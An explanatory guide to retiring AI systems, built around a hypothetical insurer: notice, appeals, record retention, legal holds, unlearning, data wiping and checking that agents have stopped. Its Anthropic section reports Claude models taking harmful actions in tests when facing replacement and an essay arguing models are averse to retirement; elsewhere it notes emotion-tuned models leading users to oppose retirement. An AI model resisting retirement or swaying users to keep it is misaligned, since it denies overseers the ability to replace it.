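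### How much warning to give

If the system works well and is merely old, a long notice period costs the insurer little more than the money to keep the system running. But if it has started getting 3% of its decisions wrong instead of 1%, 30 days' notice would allow 2,880 extra wrong decisions, so the insurer should stop the system first and explain afterwards.

Notice can also attract people who want to exploit the change. Suppose the insurer announces that for the next two weeks it will pay windscreen claims under $500 without review. If this brings in 50 false claims a day at $450 each, the announcement costs $22,500 a day. Customers need to know that the insurer will still pay simple claims, but not what the limit is. Similarly, an insurer withdrawing a system because of a security flaw should not describe the flaw until the system is off.

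An organisation can often stop the harmful part of a system at once and give notice before shutting down the rest. For instance, a chatbot company could end new conversations today and let users download their old ones for three months.

From 15 July 2026, new Chinese rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", according to Sixth Tone, a news site covering China. Alibaba shut down Qwen's companion feature that day. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to a sister app before deleting them, although the two apps' servers were not connected. The authorities had issued the rules in April, so both companies had about three months to warn users.

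### OpenAI's two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, once abruptly and once with notice. On 7 August 2025, it replaced the model with GPT-5 and cut off most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a person who used GPT-4o in a creative business and complained of losing it "without prior notice". According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours and restored the model for paying subscribers.

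On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It acknowledged that some users had preferred the model's warmth, but said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more controls over tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That group may have been larger than the percentage suggests, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people. OpenAI did not say whether its total included free users, who had not regained access to the model.

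This notice was much better than the one in August because it gave a reason, a date and alternatives. But OpenAI retired one of those alternatives, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved to it had to move again (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Organisations had an easier time because OpenAI offers them some older models for a limited period while they adapt (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

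The notice was also confusing for anyone who hoped to keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service, where OpenAI said there were "no changes at this time". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the developer version that tracked the model in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available was from November 2024. OpenAI may have meant only that it was announcing nothing new for developers, but a user could easily have expected to find the same model there.

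#### What users asked for

Wu collected 61,846 public X posts tagged #keep4o and dated August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, although users got 15 days' notice then and none in August. This doesn't show that notice made things worse, because the campaign had had six months to organise by February, the notice gave people a date to protest against, and a count of posts doesn't measure distress.

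Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% wanted it to keep or restore the model. Only 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as reasonable notice or an adequate replacement. A longer notice period would therefore have met few of the demands. The percentages are provisional because a language model classified the demands, and Wu has not yet checked how reliably it did so.

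Lai studied the first removal in more detail. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a hashtag that attracts people who want the model back, so they are weak evidence about the average user.

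Lai also found that 52% of posts describing OpenAI's change in coercive words such as "forced" used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned little or no loss of choice. The posts with coercive words did not express more grief. There were only 31 of them, and the link may not be causal. Still, the finding suggests that letting users choose when to switch, within a time limit, might reduce anger even if it doesn't reduce grief.

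### Studies of companion apps

People often become more attached to companion apps than to general assistants. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner then removed erotic role play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

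In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. No similar rise occurred in the same weeks of 2022, so the update was probably the cause. Posts containing words linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. This fivefold rise in their share is worrying, but it is based on a word search and a small number of posts. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious effects such as depression, only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 blamed changes to Replika.

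The same team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their companion and rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. Among those who imagined that the update had made their companion cold, the average was 51 if they could not go back and 39 if the company let them restore the old companion. Among those who imagined an update that changed nothing, the same offer raised the average from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. The experiment is good evidence that the option to restore a companion helps at first, but participants only imagined the loss for a few minutes, which is very different from living with it.

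The AI companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023. Users had about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw people discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. She asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. A few were disappointed and others deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University, and many turned to online forums for support.

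The warning gave users a chance to say goodbye, but Banks had no comparison group of users who lost their companions without warning, so the study can't show whether saying goodbye helped. People who were upset may also have been more likely to answer.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions. Users who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it, and one described being unable to stop a "cyclical sequence of pain". Those who thought it was final were more likely to reflect and move on. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, although the paper's summary table also lists repeated attempts to fix things as a common response in that group.

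These results seem to conflict with the experiment, in which having the option to go back reduced mourning. Both could be right if the option helps only when it is real. A company willing to restore a model should offer to do so immediately, and one that isn't should make clear that the decision is final. After OpenAI reversed the August removal, users had good reason to think it might reverse the February one.

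### Slower exit or faster end?

Some people see users' attachment to a service as a reason to withdraw it slowly. Some GPT-4o users described the model as a lifeline during depression, and they could be in danger if it were withdrawn overnight. A slower withdrawal gives users time to save conversations and find other support. After the Replika change, Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The company could have included those links in a notice to users, but it didn't send one.

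Others see attachment as a reason to end the service, because a company may have encouraged it for profit. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research finding that many companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, which in some cases increased activity after the goodbye up to 14-fold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This is itself a safety concern, because a company may be unable to withdraw a faulty model if its users like the fault. GPT-4o is an example, since OpenAI had already rolled back an update that made it flatter people.

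A company should decide whether to end a service based on evidence of harm, and consider users' attachment when planning how to end it. Attachment alone isn't a reason to end or keep a service, because people become attached to both helpful and harmful things. If a service endangers some of its users, the company should cut off the dangerous function for them at once and offer human support. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old who had used one of its chatbots intensively for months died by suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, though several users described it as "absolute hell".

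For everyone else, a fixed date a few weeks away seems reasonable. During that time, the company should stop selling new subscriptions and keep the chatbot from pleading with users. Otherwise the company could use its customers' distress as an excuse to keep charging them.

### Pending claims and appeals

Closing a claims system can leave people without an answer to their claim or a way to challenge one. In MANAGE 4.1, NIST lists "appeal and override" alongside decommissioning among the things an organisation should plan for once a system is in use. NIST's Playbook describes appeal and override as having people adjudicate a system's outcomes, and suggests giving those affected a way to contest them.

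Shutting down the claims system can also remove the customers' way to appeal, for example if the system hosts the insurer's appeal form. Before the shutdown, the insurer should move every open appeal to a named assessor and tell the customer who has it. Customers should not have to send their documents again, and the insurer should extend any deadline that falls during the changeover by at least as long as the form is unavailable.

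When a faulty release refuses claims, the customers may not know that anything went wrong. Suppose the release refused 1,700 claims in its three days, including 288 valid windscreen claims. The insurer writes to all 1,700 claimants to say that it has withdrawn the release and that a person will review their claim if they ask. If one in five asks, the assessors have 340 reviews to do. At 12 minutes each, the reviews take 68 hours, which is less than one day's overtime for 40 people.

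The letter is cheap, but if the 288 wrongly refused customers reply at the same rate, relying on it alone would leave about 230 of them unpaid. The people least likely to reply may include those who are ill, have moved house or read English poorly. The insurer should therefore still carry out the targeted review of windscreen claims, and use the letter to catch errors it doesn't know about.

The letter can offer a review without conceding that any particular refusal was wrong, which matters because the insurer's lawyers may worry about admitting fault. Customers will be angrier if they learn about the fault from a newspaper. The letter should also give a new deadline for appeals, counted from the date of the letter, because a customer could otherwise learn of the fault after the time to appeal has run out. The assessor who reviews a refusal should not see the withdrawn release's score, which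 could influence the new decision.

### Checking that the messages will arrive

A reviewer should ask to see the notices, which should already be drafted with only the dates and the cause left blank. Each group should have a named person responsible for notifying it, and a deputy. The reviewer can pick ten recent claimants, including some who don't hold policies, and ask the insurer for a current address for each.

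After retiring a system, the insurer should have a record of how many messages it sent, how many came back and how many people asked for a review. If nobody asked for one, the messages may have been unclear or gone to the wrong people.

The contact in the notice has to keep working after the system closes. Companies often use an email address or phone line that belongs to the product, and someone may cancel it along with the rest of the product's accounts. The reviewer should call the number a month after closure and ask how to appeal an old refusal.

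## What to keep, what to delete and for how long

A customer who appeals an old refusal can get a fair answer only if the insurer still has the claim, the decision and the reasons for it. A court needs the same records to judge whether the system treated some customers unfairly, and engineers need them to find out why it failed. But the records also contain medical reports, bank details and photographs of people's homes, and the longer the insurer keeps them, the greater the chance that somebody will steal them.

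Storage costs rarely determine how long to keep records. The system makes about 1.75 million decisions a year. If the text of each claim takes up 50 kilobytes, that is about 88 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. The better reason to delete records is to limit the harm a leak could do. A leak could expose about 12 million claims if the insurer keeps everything for seven years, compared with fewer than 900,000 if it deletes them after six months.

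### The records one by one

**Weights.** The insurer rents its main model and has no copy of the weights, so it can keep only the model's exact name and the dates of use. It owns the small model on its inspectors' tablets and should keep one copy of those weights, because nobody can test the model again without them. It should also store a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so a matching hash years later is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for any model components they share.

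**Training data.** The photographs that trained the tablet model are bulky and sensitive, and the insurer has little reason to keep them once it has retired the model and finished testing it. The list of where they came from, when, and with whose permission is small and worth keeping much longer. For data from public sources, ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the date, so a developer can check whether a reported poisoning attack (an attempt to corrupt a model through its training data) affected its data.

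**Prompts.** The insurer's standing instructions to the model contain no customer data, so it can safely keep every version with its dates. This doesn't apply to the text it sends with each claim, which includes whatever the customer submitted.

Most technical logs, such as response times and error messages, are useless within a year. But the link between each claim and the release that decided it stays useful, so the insurer should copy that link into the decision record before deleting the logs.

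The insurer should keep a record of each decision for as long as a customer can sue. The record contains the claim number, date, release, score, outcome and amount. It takes up a few hundred bytes and is the most useful record for its size.

**Explanations.** A language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. A stored explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the system refused the claim, though it is good evidence of what the insurer told the customer.

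**Test results** show what the insurer knew when it approved each release. They could help or hurt the insurer in court, but deleting only the embarrassing ones would look much worse. The insurer can usually keep the results longer than the test cases, which are often real claims.

The insurer can keep some claims longer than others. In a normal year the system refuses about 170,000 claims, roughly a tenth of the total, and people are most likely to dispute these. The insurer could keep the full text of refused claims for seven years and of other claims for two, after which it would keep only a random 1% sample of the others. This would cut the amount of old claim text by almost nine-tenths. A year's sample of about 16,000 paid claims is enough to estimate the overall error rate closely, but it would include only about 100 caravan claims, so the insurer should sample small groups more heavily.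 Removing names from the sample helps protect privacy, but a description of a fire on a particular street may still identify the family.

### Passwords and the record of access

NIST's Playbook lists usernames and passwords among the things an organisation may have to preserve to understand or run a retired system. Keeping passwords is risky, because an intruder could use any that still work. The advice makes more sense if the organisation treats understanding the system and running it as separate purposes.

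An investigator has to know who could change the system and who did. The insurer should keep each account's name, owner and permissions, and the dates it opened and closed, but the investigator does not need passwords. Logs often identify people only by a number. If user 4471 changed the refusal threshold and the insurer has deleted its list of users, nobody can tell who that was.

Someone may need to log in to an archived copy to run it. The insurer should set new passwords before it seals the copy, keep them in a vault that takes two people to open, and leave the copy disconnected from the network. It should disable every password and key for the live system on closing day.

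### Legal duties to keep and delete

Article 18 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years. These include the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration that the system meets the rules, and any decisions by outside assessors. The ten years start when the system goes on the market, not when it retires. If a system launched in January 2028 and retired in January 2031, the provider would have to keep the documents until January 2038. Each member state decides how the documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt before the ten years end.

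Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A guide from the AAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for anything people can appeal, because the logs may be gone if a customer complains in the seventh month.

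The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed these duties without rewording them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as pricing life and health insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Union also clarified the grace period for types of system already on the market by those dates. This period lasts until their design changes significantly. An old system retired unchanged may therefore never come under Article 18, but replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change.

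The amended Act's new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when no other data would do. They must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. A provider may therefore have to keep test results for ten years but delete the data behind them. Nobody will then be able to repeat the test, so the provider should record the test's method and the totals for each group in enough detail for someone else to check the arithmetic.

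The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for data that EU or national law requires an organisation to keep and data it needs for legal claims. An insurer could use the second exception to keep its record of a refused claim until the customer can no longer sue. It would struggle to justify keeping every photograph indefinitely in case somebody sues.

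US federal agencies have less freedom to delete. Under the Federal Records Act, an agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the Archivist of the United States has approved. Prompts and answers can be federal records if they document an agency's work, so an agency that removed Claude in 2026 could not simply delete everything its staff had typed. Under the National Archives' general schedules, agencies keep many development records for five years after a system ends. They keep access records for six years after a user's account closes if the system needs special accountability for access. Agencies should check the current schedules, because the Archives revises them and some systems have their own.

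### Legal holds and the ChatGPT logs

A legal hold, a duty to preserve records because of a lawsuit or investigation, overrides an organisation's normal deletion policy. The best-known AI example comes from the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it repeated those articles, but OpenAI normally erases chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

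In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI keep all its logs. She asked instead whether the company could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or remove identifying details from them. OpenAI objected that its users expected deletion and many privacy laws called for it. By May it still had not told the court whether it would set the chats aside without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

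A few days later, the court refused to reconsider its preservation order, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by the law firm Duane Morris. It clarified that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. The order also didn't cover business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their text. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

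The order applied to new deletions for 136 days, until the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts connected to dozens of web domains that the publishers had listed. The parties gave no reason for the European exception. A likely reason is that under European privacy laws, a foreign court's order is not automatically grounds for refusing to erase data.

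OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence continued. In US federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, even without a court order. If evidence is lost because the party didn't take those steps, and nobody can recover or replace it, Rule 37(e) lets the judge remedy the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to assume that it was unfavourable to the party that lost it.

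The publishers now want such penalties. *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (The New York Times, 2026) asks the judge to tell jurors that OpenAI deleted billions of logs, and to bar the company from disputing that ChatGPT substantially reproduced the publishers' work. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers also accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting, for two years, its ability to search its data and logs. These are one side's allegations, but they show why an organisation should suspend deletion without waiting for a court order.

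The publishers have won access to many of the surviving logs. On 5 January 2026, the court upheld an order to hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to block the repetition of protected text. Old logs can be more useful than new ones because logs recorded after a fix no longer show the fault. For the same reason, the insurer should keep the full record of the decisions its bad release made over three days.

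The blanket order greatly reduced the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. If OpenAI had offered in January to set aside a large random sample of deleted chats, with the names removed, the publishers might have learned nearly as much. An organisation that expects a lawsuit should propose a similar sample before a judge has to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

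The insurer's main difficulty is likely to be speed. Suppose a lawyer for customers with refused windscreen claims writes on a Tuesday, and the insurer's deletion program runs at two o'clock every Sunday morning. The insurer has less than five days to exempt those claims. If the program can't exempt individual claims, the hold will also stop it from deleting everybody else's data. The insurer must also contact its provider, which may keep data for less time. OpenAI, for instance, removes most developers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days.

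### What a model retains after deletion

Deleting a customer's record from a database does not remove what a model learned from it. In the simplest form of training, the computer adjusts the weights a little after each example:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ; xₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the training example and L for the model's error on it. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If the insurer later deletes xₜ, the effect of that step remains in the weights. Nobody can simply subtract the step, because every later step started from weights it had changed.

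A single training example usually leaves little trace in a model, but some models memorise rare text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by giving it prompts and checking its output. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document.

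The sure way to remove an example from a model is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. A cheaper method divides the training data into groups and trains a separate small model on each. With 20 groups, removing a record means retraining only one of the small models, about a twentieth of the work. The combined system may be less accurate because each model has seen less data. Other "unlearning" methods adjust a finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information, but an attacker may still recover the information.

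This problem arises for the tablet model and for any rented model the insurer has fine-tuned on its own claims. It doesn't arise if the insurer only sends claims to a rented model and the provider doesn't train on them. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default. A search index needs attention too, because the list of numbers that represents a document can remain after someone deletes the document.

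#### When the model is personal data

If personal information can remain in the weights, privacy law may apply to them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a large language model stores no personal data, because it contains only numerical relationships between fragments of words. That December, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

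Under the Opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Carlini's results make this the more convincing view, since storing a person's phone number as weights doesn't protect that person when the model outputs it.

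A tablet model that outputs only a repair estimate is more likely to pass than one that writes text, but the insurer should test it and keep the results. If the model fails, the insurer needs a purpose and an end date for keeping the archived weights, as with any other personal data. The Opinion also confirms that regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully if lesser measures would not be enough.

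#### Orders to delete models

For several years, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been ordering companies to delete models. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had built with them.

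In 2022, the FTC imposed a similar order on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from a children's weight-loss app. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered both images from a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and the algorithms developed from those images.

The argument for such orders is that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. If it had to delete only the photos, it could still profit from the model trained on them. Deleting a general-purpose model would be a harsher remedy if the offending data were only a thousandth of its training data, and a regulator might reasonably prefer a fine or retraining. But an organisation can argue for a narrower order only if it has a record of which data went into which model. Without one, an insurer with ten fine-tuned models might have to delete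 all ten.

An order to delete a model can also conflict with a legal hold on it. In that case the insurer's lawyers should ask the court or agency what to do before anyone changes or deletes the files.

### An archive that can run

A folder of weights is of little use to an investigator who can't run them. For the tablet model, the archive should contain:

- the weights and their hash
- the rest of the release, including its code, libraries and settings, in a single package that another computer can start
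- a description of the format in which photographs must arrive
- a note of the hardware it needs, or software that imitates that hardware
- 200 test photographs with the estimates the model originally gave
- instructions that someone who never worked on the system can follow
- the key to decrypt all of this, which the insurer stores somewhere else

Once a year, an engineer who did not build the archive should start it and run the test photographs through it. Archives tend to fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired licence or a library that tries to download a file from a website that has closed.

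The main claims system is harder to preserve because the provider will retire its model. The insurer can keep the complete prompt for each claim, including any policy documents the search found, and the complete answer. An investigator can use these records to see what the system decided and on what information. But without the model, the investigator can't find out what the system would have decided if the customer had lived somewhere else, which is a central question in a discrimination case.

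The insurer should therefore run such tests before the model becomes unavailable. In the model's last month of service, the insurer could take 2,000 old claims, change only the postcode, and save the model's answers to both versions. Running each version three times, to allow for normal variation in the answers, would take 12,000 decisions, or two and a half days of the system's usual work. The insurer can't foresee every question an investigator will ask, but it can cover the most obvious ones this way.

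### Wiping what is left

ETSI's standard has two provisions on the end of a system's life. When an organisation transfers a model or training data to another owner, it must involve the data custodians, the people or organisations that control how the data is used, and "securely dispose of these assets". When it decommissions a model or system, it must also involve them and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

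One reason to dispose of models as well as data is model inversion, an attack that infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. ETSI sets no retention periods, and its instruction to delete configuration details appears to conflict with NIST's advice to preserve whatever is necessary to understand a retired system. But ETSI's instruction covers only "applicable" details, so the insurer can follow both by deleting the settings from every working machine and keeping one sealed copy in the archive.

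The main US guide to the wiping itself is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, known as SP 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) wrote Revision 2, which replaced the 2014 version in September 2025 and helps organisations set up a programme for wiping storage. NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover it. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three methods:

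| Method | How it works | Where the insurer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites the storage that users can reach, which defeats casual attempts at recovery | A tablet that passes to another inspector |
| Purge | Uses stronger techniques, such as erasing whole blocks or destroying the encryption key, which defeat laboratory attacks | A server drive that the insurer is selling |
| Destroy | Shreds or burns the device | A broken drive that won't accept commands |

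Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is and leaves the data in place. Overwriting the data is less reliable on the solid-state drives in most modern computers, because they keep spare areas that ordinary software can't reach.

The insurer can't shred a cloud company's disks, so cryptographic erasure is the most practical way to delete data stored there. If the insurer encrypts the claims from the start and later destroys every copy of the key, no one can read the remaining data, including in backups. If it uses a separate key for each customer, it can erase one person's data from old backups without rewriting them. The method fails if anyone saved an unencrypted copy or kept the key. Destroying a key by mistake also makes the evidence unreadable, so the program that destroys keys should first check the list of legal holds.

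After each deletion, the insurer should record what it deleted, when, by what method and on whose authority. The record should identify the data by category and date without repeating its contents. The checks after closure deal with any copies that turn up later.

### Why Anthropic keeps retired weights

Most organisations need a reason to keep a retired model, but Anthropic has promised to do so by default. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it commits to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and stores the transcript with the weights, but does not commit to acting on any preferences the model expresses.

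Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers lose the chance to study retired models. Some Claude models have also taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so making retirement less final might reduce that behaviour. Finally, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though Anthropic considers this the most speculative reason.

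The research reason is the strongest, because storage is cheap and a deleted model cannot be recovered. The safety argument is plausible, but Anthropic cites no test of whether the promise changes how models behave. On welfare, Anthropic accepts that a model's answers in a retirement interview can depend on the context and on whether the model treats the interview as genuine.

A model can be unavailable even when its weights are stored, and Anthropic still withdraws most old models from public use. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, is an exception and was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still reach it in the company's app and developers can apply for access. Anthropic has not promised this for other models, so the insurer can't count on re-running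 its old claims on a model just because Anthropic has stored the weights.

Some critics think the commitments don't address the main problem. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that withdrawing them is disrespectful. Preserving weights doesn't answer this objection, because the objection is to ending a model's service. Starlight reports that newer models show less aversion but suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If both aversion and its absence count as signs of harm, it is hard to see what evidence could disprove the claim.

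A permanent archive could also conflict with the law. A regulator could order Anthropic to erase a preserved model's weights if it found that the model contained personal data the company had no right to use, and a voluntary promise to keep the weights would be no defence.

### A retention schedule for the claims system

Suppose customers in the states where the insurer operates have up to six years to sue over a claim. The insurer adds a year for lawsuits it hears about late, so its standard retention period is seven years. A real insurer would have to check the law in each state.

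A reviewer should ask for a schedule like the one below, with a named owner for each row, and a list of current legal holds. To test the schedule, the reviewer can pick five records that the insurer should have deleted and look for them in the live system and the backups, then pick five that the insurer should still have and ask to read them within a day. The insurer should also be able to show how long it took to suspend deletion after its last lawyer's letter.

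| Record | How long to keep it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record for every claim | 7 years from the decision | Include the release and model that decided it |
| Full text and letters for refused claims | 7 years from the decision | Encrypt them, and limit access to appeals and legal staff |
| Full text of paid claims | 2 years, then a 1% sample until year 7 | Remove names from the sample, and include more claims of rare types |
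| All claims that the bad release decided | 7 years from the decision | Keep them in full, with the evidence from the emergency stop |
| Standing prompts, settings, filters and code | 7 years from last use | Keep every version with its dates |
| Rented model | 7 years from last use | Keep its exact name, its documentation and the results of the final tests |
| Tablet model's weights | 7 years from last use | Keep one sealed archive with its hash, and start it once a year |
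| Tablet model's training photographs | Up to 1 year after retirement | Delete them once testing ends, but keep the list of sources for 7 years |
| Search index | Until the insurer no longer needs it for a rollback | Check first that each claim's record includes the documents the search found |
| Technical logs | 1 year | Copy the link between claims and releases before deleting them |
| Test results and approvals | 7 years from the release's last use | Keep failed tests as well as successful ones |
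| List of accounts and permissions | 7 years from closure | Keep names and dates but no passwords |
| Live passwords and keys | Until closing day | Revoke them all, and create new ones for the archive |
| Deletion log | 7 years from the last deletion | Record categories and dates, not contents |
| Anything under a legal hold | Until the lawyers release it in writing | Suspend every other period in this table for those records |

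## Checking that the system is gone and dealing with what it leaves behind

Suppose the insurer has moved every claim to a replacement, stored the records it has to keep and switched the old system off. When an engineer reports that the job is done, this usually means they have switched off everything on a list, which may be incomplete. Someone who did not do the work should therefore check for parts that are still running. The old system's decisions and scores can also keep affecting customers after every part has stopped.

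### Proof that nothing is still running

| What to check | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Look for calls in the provider's usage records and the insurer's own logs | A job that runs once a year |
| Running jobs | List the scheduled tasks, queues and automatic restarts on every machine | A task stored in another program |
| Keys and service accounts | Try to use each one and see it fail | Keys that nobody listed |
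| Cached outputs | Look up old claims on the website and in each program that used the scores | Scores in a spreadsheet |
| Devices and suppliers | Collect a report from every tablet and a written confirmation from every supplier | A lost tablet, or a supplier's backups |
| Billing | Read the next two invoices | Use that a fixed monthly fee covers |
| Inventory | Find the entry marked "retired", with the date and the location of the archive | Systems that were never in the inventory |

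A count of zero calls could mean that nothing is calling the old system or that the counter has stopped working. The insurer can tell which by making one test call a week and confirming that the log records it. It should also keep the system's internal address for a while, with a small program behind it that returns an error and records who called. If the insurer deletes the address, a forgotten program that calls it will still fail, but nobody will know which program it was.

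Invoices are an easy way to verify all the other checks. If the provider charges $14 for the month after closure, some program probably still has a working key. The insurer should download the provider's usage records before closing the account, because it may lose access to them afterwards. It should also not count a missing response as confirmation that the system is gone. If 58 of 60 tablets report that they no longer hold the damage model, the other two may still be using it.

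### Access that outlives an agent

An AI agent needs more checks because it can pass its authority on to other programs. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has stopped are weak evidence. A cancellation receipt proves only that a service accepted or attempted the cancellation. Jobs the agent queued elsewhere can still run after its own program exits. Revoking the token it uses to access a service may not affect other tokens it obtained with that one.

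When the insurer retires its windscreen repair agent, it could see all three signs and still receive a pane of glass the next morning, because the order was already in the supplier's queue. Deleting everything the agent used could also do damage. If the agent shared a scheduling agent with the home insurance team, deleting the scheduler would leave nobody to book repairs for burst pipes, but a scheduler left unchanged may keep acting on the retired agent's authority. Zhu and Wang would keep the scheduler only if the home team's permission is sufficient on its own, and would record the switch to that permission. *VERA* (2026) also warns that removing everything below an agent can cut off shared agents that still have valid permission. A removal limited to one organisation can miss agents elsewhere.

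Zhu and Wang's method stops new permissions under the old authority, has each outside service install a barrier against late actions, and accounts for every message in transit. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and missing evidence always counts as indeterminate. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in three runs that only cancelled the task or only cut off its authority. Adding the barrier blocked it in two runs. The tests involved no real outside services, and a glass supplier may not offer such a barrier. Even so, the insurer could adopt the three results straight away, because a hurried checker may otherwise treat missing evidence as success.

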